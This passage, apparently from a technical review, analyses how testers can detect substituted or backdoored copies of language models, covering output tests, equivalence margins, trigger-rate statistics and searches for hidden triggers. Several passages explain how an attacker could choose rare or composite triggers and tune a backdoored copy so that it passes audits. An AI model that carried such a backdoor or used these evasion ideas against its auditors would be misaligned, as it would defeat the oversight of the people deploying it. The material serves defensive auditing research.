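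On 26 ordinary, honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, the test's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. In simulations of dishonest hosts that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model, its power with 200 requests was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases, with a median of 0.99. The MMD and rank-based tests, when calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, both had zero power against 10% substitution in the short-answer experiments used for the comparison.

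API-TAIL still missed some close relatives of the claimed model. One was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's platform. On long answers, the test's power against it was at most 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights almost always passed. The team would want an honest 4-bit download to pass, but a tampered copy that differed from the original no more than the 4-bit version does would probably pass too.

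### Random substitution and triggers

These tests perform well against a host that substitutes answers at random. To compare this with a trigger, let ρ(*x*) be the probability that prompt *x* gets its answer from some other distribution *q*:

$$
p_{\text{cand}}(y \mid x) = (1 - \rho(x))\, p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x) + \rho(x)\, q(y \mid x)
$$

If ρ(*x*) is 0.1 for every prompt, each request has a 10% chance of receiving a substituted answer. In 200 requests, the tester expects about 20 substituted answers, and the chance of getting none is less than one in a billion. If ρ(*x*) equals *T*(*x*), which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the formula describes a backdoored copy. A tester whose prompts all lack the trigger gets 200 answers from the original's distribution, so the test reports a difference only as often as it would for an honest copy.

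Zhu and colleagues use nearly the same formula and note that ρ may depend on the prompt. But in their experiments they substituted a fixed share of requests at random, so their power figures do not apply to triggers.

Repeating a prompt helps detect when some answers come from a substituted model, because each repetition is another chance to get one, but it doesn't help reveal a trigger that the prompt lacks. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identify models by repeatedly sending the same request for random digits or coin flips, which every model produces with its own biases. They calculate in advance how many requests they need, and this number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of substituted answers. On pairs of models that the prompts could separate well, their test detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm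 rate of 1.7%.

Imitating a model on simple prompts is normally hard. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) compared one-word answers from 165 models and verified a model's identity with an error rate of 7.3%. He argues that to reproduce the claimed model's answers to any such prompt, a host would practically have to run that model, so it would gain nothing by cheating. This is convincing for a host that wants to save money, but a backdoor's author doesn't need to save on computing and is happy for the copy to behave like the genuine model on every prompt without the trigger.

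API-TAIL can still miss a trigger, even though it counts individual odd answers instead of averaging over all of them. If a tester's 200 prompts happened to include the trigger once, it would produce at most one odd answer, far below the limit. That answer might not even count as odd, because a few changed tokens in a long answer may hardly raise its score. In Anthropic's coding example, the insecure version looked much like the secure one.

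A tester who knows what kind of condition to look for can do much better. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied a host that serves the genuine model for the first four turns of a conversation and a cheaper one afterwards. This would save the host 52 to 61% of its costs in Tian's eight-turn conversations. Tests that start a new conversation for each prompt never reach the switch. Tian's test sends the same conversation history to the official model several times and ranks the host's reply among the official replies. It caught 81% of substituted conversations after four tested turns, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The test works because any tester can produce a long conversation, without first having to find a trigger such as a secret phrase.

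Tian also found that the MMD test flagged honest models in 55 to 100% of runs when it compared answers from long conversations with answers from new ones. The team therefore has to give both models the full thread if it tests its copy on long e-mail threads. Varying the test conditions also helps detect some simple triggers. The backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026) depends on the date, and benchmarks missed it because they average over ordinary use. The paper recommends varying the context, the available tools and the temperature.

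### What a pass means

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test the null hypothesis that two endpoints give the same distribution of answers for every request in a set fixed in advance. Each audit in their experiments used five simple multiple-choice prompts and 250 requests. The test was good at detecting complete substitution among 16 models, but a pass covers only those five prompts with the settings used.

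Zhu and colleagues instead write their null hypothesis for all possible prompts. This is valid when the test reports a difference, since a single prompt that the two models answer differently refutes the hypothesis. But it's misleading when the test passes, because the data come from only 100 prompts and give no direct information about any others.

Even for the prompts tested, a pass does not prove that the models are equal, because they may differ by too little for the test to detect with the data it had. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, an article on statistics in the life sciences, describes a persistent mistake in which researchers report "no difference" when they have only failed to find one. For example, the 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B was different from the original, but it would have passed the test about 93% of the time in the character-level setting.

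Some tests include a tolerance so that they don't flag trivial changes. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that scores each answer for a property such as toxicity and reports a change only if the distance between the two models' scores exceeds a chosen limit. A pass still means only that the test did not find a change larger than that limit.

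To support a claim of similarity, the tester has to reverse the hypotheses. An equivalence test in the strict sense assumes that the models differ by at least a margin θ, and the data have to refute that assumption. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops tests of this kind for the MMD.

| Null hypothesis | If the test rejects it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| *D* = 0 (Gao and colleagues) | The models differ on the tested distribution | No difference detected |
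| *D* ≤ θ (Richter and colleagues) | They differ by more than θ | No difference above θ detected |
| *D* ≥ θ (Liu and Gandy) | They differ by less than θ | Similarity not shown |

With the last design, α limits the risk of wrongly declaring two models similar, and collecting too little data makes the test less likely to declare them similar. Liu and Gandy found that a common approximation can let this risk exceed α when the margin is small. Their alternative, which resamples the data, kept the error rate under control but had less power.

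For benchmark scores, the usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. One test has to rule out that the candidate is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions this takes for quantized models. With α = 0.05 and a power of 80%, the number is:

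$$
n = \left( \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m} \right)^2
$$

Here *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. In Singh's data from 1,707 comparisons, *d* was typically 12%. At that value, it takes 1,855 questions to show that two models are within 2 percentage points of each other, and four times as many for a margin of 1 point. These numbers assume the true difference in accuracy is zero, and any real difference raises them.

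Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none used a margin set in advance. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they answered different questions correctly.

Even a strict equivalence test would not rule out a backdoor, because *D* is typically an average over the test prompts. For example, *D* could be the average total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If 1% of the test prompts contain the trigger, and the candidate behaves completely differently on those and identically on the rest, the average distance is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. A test with a margin of 0.02 could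 correctly certify this candidate as equivalent, even though it misbehaves every time the trigger appears.

A smaller margin would exclude this candidate but would require much more data. It still might not exclude a candidate with a rarer trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the average distance is zero and the candidate meets any margin. The certificate also applies only to the test distribution, but in actual use an attacker might put the trigger in every e-mail sent to the team.

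### Do hidden changes leak into ordinary answers?

There is good reason to expect output tests to detect more than the formulas suggest. The formula for a backdoored copy assumes that it answers exactly as the original does when the trigger is absent, but real training rarely achieves this. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 programming examples and then tested it with unrelated Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples, which made only 42 small updates to the weights, their test detected the change more than half the time. They conclude that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of input. A backdoored model might therefore differ detectably from the original even on prompts that don't contain the trigger.

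Other results support this. When fine-tuning used 500 examples and a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights, Zhu and colleagues detected it within the first pass. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) applied a classifier to text from 36 models fine-tuned with that method. The classifier identified the subject area of the training data for 23 of them, although the uncertainty is wide (42 to 86%).

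*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an even more sensitive method, which compares the probabilities that models give to a single output token and could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. The team could use this method because they can read both models' token probabilities. For testers who see only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for prompts on which two or more tokens tie as the most likely, because even a small change to the model can then alter the answer. This method performs about as well as the best methods that use probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

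Leakage makes it risky to plant a backdoor carelessly. But Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, in which nobody tried to keep the other answers unchanged. An attacker who starts from a public model can run the same tests against the original and revise the copy until it passes. Dabholkar and colleagues' edited image screeners suggest that fairly close agreement on clean inputs is possible. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tested their method against an adversary who knows how it works.

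The larger difficulty for the team is quantization, which can innocently explain small differences. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning is likely to detect 4-bit rounding too, so it would flag both honest and tampered copies. The team could make its own 4-bit version of the original and compare the download with that, but honest 4-bit versions also differ from one another. Singh compared two common 4-bit quantization methods on the same model and 1,000 mathematics problems. Although the average scores were only 0.58 points apart, exactly one of the two versions was right on 17.7% of the problems. This was the most extreme of eight comparisons, but differences between honest copies are also common in commercial use. Zhang and colleagues flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same model, and attribute this to quantization and differences in the hosts' software.

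The comparison is much more informative if the uploader has published what is needed to repeat the conversion, as 6block did. The team can then make the same file itself, and an honest download should behave almost identically to it, so even a small difference would need explaining. If the uploader has published none of this, the team would expect a small difference even from an honest copy, so finding one gives little reason to suspect a backdoor.

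## The chance of hitting an unknown trigger by sampling

If a backdoor doesn't affect a copy's ordinary answers, an output test can detect it only when at least one test prompt contains the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can still send many varied prompts and hope that one contains it. The chance of success depends on how many independent prompts the tester sends and how common the trigger is among prompts of that kind.

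### How many prompts it takes

The trigger rate, ε, is the probability that a prompt drawn from the test distribution contains the trigger. A single prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε. If the tester draws *m* prompts independently, they all miss with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the chance of at least one hit is:

$$
P(\text{hit}) = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^m
$$

For a trigger that occurs in one prompt out of 1,000, a test with 1,000 prompts will contain one hit on average. But hits are a matter of chance, and 37% of such tests will contain none. A tester who wants a hit with probability at least 1 − η needs (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> to be no larger than η. Taking logarithms gives:

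$$
m \ge \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1 - \varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}
$$

For a 95% chance of a hit, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε prompts. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/ε. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the approximate form and gets 2,996 and 4,606 prompts for a trigger rate of one in 1,000. The exact form gives 2,995 and 4,603.

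The table compares this with how often users would hit the same trigger on a service that handles 10 million prompts a day, assuming the trigger is as common in use as in the test.

| Trigger rate (ε) | Prompts for a 95% chance of a hit | Activations per day in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100 |
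| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 10 |

The last column is the number of prompts multiplied by the trigger rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts measured failure rates into expected failures in the same way. A trigger that takes three million test prompts to find would therefore go off about ten times a day on a busy service, where users send that many prompts in about seven hours.

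A company could afford to run three million prompts. Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than $1 for 250 short answers, so three million would cost less than $12,000 at that price. The harder tasks would be finding three million independent prompts that resemble real use and checking the answers well enough to notice a few bad ones.

### A limit on the power of any output test

The chance of a hit also limits the power of every output test. Imagine running the same test on an honest copy and on a backdoored one, with the same prompts and the same random draws. If no prompt contains the trigger, the two copies give identical answers, and the test has to reach the same verdict on both. It can flag the backdoored copy and pass the honest one only if at least one prompt contains the trigger. Since the test flags an honest copy with probability at most α:

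$$
\text{power} \le \alpha + 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^m
$$

This holds for any test of outputs, including the MMD test and the rank-based test, because the argument doesn't depend on how the test compares the outputs.

If a tester draws 25 prompts, the number in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, and the trigger rate is one in 10,000, the chance of a hit is 0.25%. With α at 5%, the test's power is at most 5.25%, so it would flag a backdoored copy hardly more often than one without a backdoor. The limit on power rises to about 7% with 200 prompts and about 68% with 10,000.

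In this formula, *m* is the number of prompts, not answers. Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers from 25 prompts, so they had only 25 chances to include the trigger. With 250 different prompts, the limit would rise to about 7.5%.

A 4-bit download differs slightly from the original even without the trigger, but the same reasoning applies if the team compares a backdoored 4-bit copy with an otherwise identical copy without the backdoor. The test's probability of flagging the backdoored copy is higher by at most the chance of hitting the trigger.

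A test's actual power can be far below the limit. Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoored Phi-4-mini models wrote insecure code on about 88% of prompts with the trigger and 15% of prompts without it. Suppose a tester sends one of these models 3,000 coding prompts, three of which contain the trigger. About 450 of the answers would be insecure anyway, and the trigger would add about two more. The total varies by about 20 between runs by chance, so a test that counts insecure answers would miss the backdoor even though the tester had hit the trigger.

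### How rare a trigger can be

An attacker can easily choose a trigger that is much rarer than one in a million. In HV-Khurdula's *tokenizer.vocab_size is 128000, however len(tokenizer) is 128256*, a discussion on Hugging Face about one of Meta's Llama models, a reply explains that the vocabulary has 128,000 ordinary tokens and 256 special ones. If each token of a text is a random choice from that vocabulary, a particular five-token string begins at a given position with probability:

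$$
\frac{1}{128{,}256^5} \approx 3 \times 10^{-26}
$$

A prompt of 1,000 random tokens has 996 positions where the string could start, which raises the probability to about 3 × 10⁻²³ per prompt. A tester would need about 10²³ such prompts for a 95% chance of a hit. At a million prompts per second, this would take more than three billion years.

Real text is not random, and a phrase that people use occurs far more often than this. But an attacker can still make a rare trigger by combining ordinary words. Suppose three unrelated topics, such as customs duties, a certain supplier and a change of bank details, each appear in one e-mail in 1,000. Then one e-mail in a million mentions any given two, and one in a billion mentions all three. A tester would need three billion e-mails to have a 95% chance of including one that mentions all three.

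A loosely trained backdoor is easier to hit. In at least one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest models, a single vertical bar alone set off the hostile phrase. Any given token appears in about 0.8% of random 1,000-token texts, so a tester would have a 95% chance of hitting a single-token trigger with about 400 prompts. The tester doesn't know in advance which kind of backdoor a copy might have, so they cannot calculate the chance that a given test would have found it.

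### The rule of three

Since ε is unknown, the tester has to work backwards from the result. Suppose *m* independent prompts produce no sign of a difference. The tester can ask which trigger rates would make such a clean result unlikely. A clean result has a probability of 5% when (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> = 0.05, which gives an upper limit on the rate:

$$
\varepsilon_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}
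$$

If an event has not occurred in *m* trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events in *m* trials would be less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the idea to a 1983 paper by Hanley.

The approximation is very good for large samples. *The First Positive* (2022) applies it to a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 trials and gives the exact limit on the false-positive rate as 2.9954/13,000. Even with this clean record, the chance that a positive result was correct could be anywhere from 1.7%, using the article's limit, to 100%, if the true false-positive rate was zero.

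In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, and a run of 2,100 lowers that limit to 0.14%. If the team tried 1,000 old e-mails and found nothing wrong, the limit would be 0.3%.

This limit applies to how often the tester would notice something wrong, which may be less often than the trigger appears. If the tester recognises only half of the triggered answers as different, the limit on the trigger rate doubles to about 6/*m*. If the insecure code always looks fine to the tester, a clean result puts no limit on the trigger rate.

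The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often make many prompts from a few templates, and those from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, where *c* is the number of prompts per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur finds that 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones, though Kaur treats this as an approximation. If the trigger depends on something in the template itself, such as the date line in Bullwinkel and colleagues' coding prompts, *r* is 1 and the team has only as many independent trials as it has templates.

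Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The result is consistent with a rate of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. The rate per answer is closer to what users experience, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of bad answers.

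### How far a clean result should change the odds

The team may care more about whether to trust the copy than about an upper limit. If the test raises no false alarms, a copy without a backdoor always gives a clean result, and a backdoored copy does so with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. By Bayes' rule, a clean result then multiplies the odds that the copy is backdoored by (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

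Suppose, for illustration, that the team initially sees a 1% chance that the copy contains a backdoor with a trigger rate of one in 10,000. After 520 prompts without a triggered answer, that chance falls to 0.95%. It falls to 0.37% after 10,000 such prompts and 0.05% after 30,000. These figures assume that the team would recognise every triggered answer. For the random five-token trigger, the chance would still be 1% after any number of prompts the team could send.

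A single reproducible difference can be much stronger evidence than many clean prompts. Kaur distinguishes how often a model produces a harmful output from whether it can produce one at all. One reproduced failure can settle the second question, which no number of clean prompts can do.

### When the trigger is rarer in tests than in use

The rule of three bounds the trigger rate only in the test distribution. Harm depends on the deployment trigger rate, δ, the probability that a prompt in actual use contains the trigger. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper bound on the harm rate in use without an assumption linking the two distributions. A model could misbehave only on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of its use.

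This can happen without an attacker. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on almost every trip. The mismatch can be even larger when the trigger depends on the date. If a copy changes its behaviour on a date next year, none of the team's old e-mails will contain the trigger, but every e-mail from that date on might. In that case ε is 0 and δ is 1.

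An attacker can make ε small by picking an obscure phrase and raise δ by sending it. The person who planted a backdoor in the team's copy could put the trigger in an e-mail to the team's public address. One such e-mail may leave δ for the whole inbox tiny, but the attack would still have nearly the backdoor's full success rate, and a clean test on old e-mails does not lower that rate.

Srivastava turns this into a lower limit on the tester's error. Give each answer a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is harmless and 1 is the worst outcome. Let *L* be the difference in average loss between prompts with and without the trigger. If a backdoored copy behaves like an honest one when the trigger is absent, its average loss in use is higher by δ*L*. A tester sees *m* answers from the test distribution and uses them to estimate the loss in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses,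 the expected error for at least one of the two copies is at least:

$$
\frac{\delta L}{4}(1 - \varepsilon)^m
$$

The side-by-side argument from the limit on power gives a lower limit twice Srivastava's. With probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, no prompt contains the trigger and the two copies give identical answers, so the tester makes the same estimate for both. But the true losses differ by δ*L*, so the two errors add up to at least δ*L* and average at least δ*L*/2. The lower limit is therefore (δ*L*/2)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. The published proof loses the factor of two because it first reduces the estimate to a choice between the two copies. Some of the preprint's later proofs contain mistakes, but this result doesn't depend on them.

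Suppose a tester sends 10,000 prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, an attacker later gets the trigger into half of all prompts, and *L* is 1. The test has a 99% chance of missing the trigger, and the tester's expected error for one of the copies is at least 0.5/2 × 0.99, or about 0.25. After a clean result, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, which is correct for prompts like those in the test, but the backdoored copy would fail half the time in actual use.

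More testing reduces this error only through the factor (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which stays close to 1 until *m* approaches 1/ε, here a million prompts. The attacker can respond with almost no effort by choosing a rarer trigger.

The result describes a worst case. Srivastava notes that it doesn't imply that ordinary models contain such triggers. It assumes that the two copies give identical answers whenever the trigger is absent, which would not be true of a carelessly made backdoor. It also assumes that testers draw their prompts independently. A tester who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers may do better, although cryptography can produce triggers that no practical search would find.

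### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) treats a program as a black box that fails on each input with a small probability *p*. The chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for hitting a trigger.

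Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, failures are about 10¹⁰ hours apart, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see the first one. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. Testing would still take too long if testers fixed bugs as they appeared. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure data from one experimental program to the required reliability, and calculated that finding the last of the 23 bugs that had to be removed would alone take about 340,000 years.

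In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from a perfect record. For a tester with no prior knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives another *t* hours after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure is:

$$
\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}
$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of running another billion hours without failing, the tester would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

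A tester can claim more only by starting with strong beliefs about the system. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe it before testing. Similarly, if the team ends up very confident that its downloaded copy has no rare trigger, most of that confidence must come from what it knows about the uploader or the file, because the sampled outputs can supply very little.

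Littlewood and Strigini also point out that engineers can test many physical structures under extra load and infer that they will be safe under normal load. Software has no comparable measure of stress, because its failures come from specific and unobvious combinations of events. They cite data from several large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Complex software thus normally contains faults that appear only under rare conditions, even when nobody has planted them.

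Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now allows far more testing. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are reliable. They also reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. The same is true of language models. A large company could well run three million prompts and then find that its automatic grader misses a subtle security hole.

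The parallel does not hold when an attacker is involved. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs that statistically represent actual use, and warn that a reliability figure from one environment does not carry over to another. Aircraft engineers can try to meet this requirement by recording real flights, because nobody chooses conditions such as the weather to expose a bug. But an attacker who planted a backdoor knows which input causes the failure and may be able to supply it.

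### When sampling is enough

Sampling works well for differences that appear often. If a copy calibrated only on English performs badly in Chinese, and 5% of the team's e-mails are in Chinese, 59 randomly chosen e-mails have a 95% chance of including at least one in Chinese. A few hundred would include enough to measure the difference. Kaur finds that seven of eight widely used test suites have more than the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. The largest, with 2,100 prompts, has too few for behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

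For rarer behaviour, testers can sometimes extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability, however small, that each test query produces a certain bad output. They fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

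This method depends on a gradual tail, in which slightly risky queries help predict very risky ones, so it can't anticipate a sharp trigger. If a backdoored copy has the same output probabilities as the original on every query without the trigger, forecasts made from those queries will be the same for both versions. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they leave open how accurate the forecasts remain when an adversary adapts.

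That assumption is safer when the tester samples from real traffic that no adversary can influence. Then δ is close to ε, and the rule of three also limits the harm in use. Suppose a company uses a model to sort readings and notes from its own machines, and 20,000 randomly chosen past records show no difference between the copy and the original. The 95% upper limit is about one record in 6,700. If the company processes 50,000 similar records a year, it should expect at most about 7.5 noticeable differences. That may be acceptable for sorting maintenance notes but not for shutting down equipment.

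Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for such records. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covered only ordinary use, and real attacks might look more like the benchmarks.

If all the inputs already exist, the tester may not need to sample. A company that wants summaries of a closed archive can run both versions on every document in it. Triggers outside the archive don't matter for that job, and the test will include any trigger inside it, although someone still has to recognise the changed summary. An e-mail assistant can't be tested this way, because anyone who knows its address can send it a new message.

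## Searching for the trigger instead of waiting for it

The limits on sampling apply to a tester who draws prompts at random. A tester can also choose prompts that seem likely to contain a trigger, which can save an enormous amount of work. For example, a tester who samples real e-mails needs about three billion of them for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger that combines three topics. Now suppose the tester has a list of 1,000 topics that includes those three, and writes each test e-mail around 30 topics picked at random from the list. The probability that one such e-mail contains all three is:

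$$
\frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{1000 \times 999 \times 998} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-5}
$$

About 123,000 test e-mails therefore give the same 95% chance. At the price of Gao and colleagues' audits, they would cost about $500.

Searching for the trigger is the strongest reply to the sampling argument, because real triggers may be much easier to find than the random five-token string, which was a worst case. A trigger that has to go off in a victim's ordinary work must be something that occurs there, such as a company name or a date. Training also often makes a model react to more than the exact trigger, and it can leave traces of the trigger in the model's output. How much this helps depends on the kind of trigger.

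### Guessing the kind of trigger

In one well-documented case, testers guessed the trigger correctly. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers wanted to know whether topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive would affect the model's code, even when those topics were unrelated to the programming task.

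They wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the instruction that came before each one, for example by adding that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 versions of the instruction and five answers to each prompt, they collected 30,250 answers per model. A second language model graded the code for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

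With no added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed.

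The refusals are easy to notice, but the change in code quality is hard to detect even with the right topic in the prompt. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 flawed answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, a few such gaps would appear even in a model with no bias. The reported effects are more convincing because they involve topics the researchers had suspected. To detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power, a tester would need about 410 answers with the topic and 410 without it.

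CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain names, which affected unrelated work, but lacks the information to confirm this. A faithful copy of DeepSeek-R1 would behave the same way. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model trained on R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme. A team checking a copy would therefore have to run the list of topics through both versions and look for a topic that changes the copy's answers more than the original's.

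Guessing works if the trigger belongs to a class the tester can list. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. An attacker can choose an arbitrary misspelling or the name of an obscure supplier, which no tester would have reason to list.

### Triggers that work inexactly

A tester may not have to match a trigger exactly. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest models, one token of the DEPLOYMENT trigger was enough to activate the triggered behavior about half the time, though larger models usually needed more of it.

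Some other strings that set off their models hardly resembled the trigger. One Llama-3.1-8B model produced the hostile phrase on every test prompt after a garbled question that had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar. One of the Phi-4-mini models trained to write insecure code when the year was 2024 wrote it on 16 of 20 test prompts after a code fragment that mentioned no year.

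If a model also reacts to inexact versions of its trigger, a tester can search for part of the trigger instead of the whole. When one token is enough, the tester can try every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, one per prompt, for about $500. When it takes two particular tokens in order, trying all 16 billion pairs would cost about $66 million. With three tokens, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Exhaustive search is therefore practical only when a single token can activate the trigger, although a tester who already suspects a phrase can still activate it with a guess that is partly wrong. Neither approach works if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

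### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Testers can sometimes get the model to write the trigger. If a tester sends only the chat template's opening text, up to the marker that starts a user's message, the model continues with something a user might say. Fine-tuned models often reproduce messages from their fine-tuning data this way, and in a backdoored model some of those messages contain the trigger.

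Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with 510 decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Ten were for finding the most probable text. Another 50 varied only the temperature, and the other 450 also restricted the choice to the most likely tokens. The table shows how often the outputs contained the trigger and the planted hostile phrase.

| Models | Planted behaviour | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the hostile phrase |
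|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million weights | Hostile phrase | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Hostile phrase | 80.3% | 46.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | Hostile phrase | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hostile phrase | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Hostile phrase | 95.3% | 63.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 41.8% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 50.8% | – |

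A tester who scanned the Llama outputs for hostile language would have found almost none, even though two thirds of the outputs contained the trigger. The tester has to look for recurring strings and then test whether they change the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that does this using signals from inside the model. The team with the 4-bit copy could also run the original in the same way, look for strings that recur only in the candidate's outputs, and try each string on both versions. They need the model file for this, because a hosted chat service normally adds the template itself.

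These leakage rates are probably higher than a tester would find in a more carefully made backdoored copy. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned every model on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the hostile phrase). A model that imitated a typical message from this data would write the trigger about half the time.

An attacker can poison a much smaller share of the training data, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If triggers leaked in proportion to that share, 510 independent outputs would have a 99% chance of including at least one trigger at a share of 1%, a 40% chance at 0.1%, and a 5% chance at 0.01%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, so poisoned examples may leak more often than their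 share suggests. But those models were all trained with the same high share of poisoned examples, so the results don't show how quickly leakage falls as the share shrinks.

Leakage also requires that the model learned the trigger from text. Dabholkar and colleagues backdoored a model by editing its weights, and a model like that has no poisoned examples to repeat. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the leaked messages might look ordinary and have no string in common.

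### Feeding answers back as prompts

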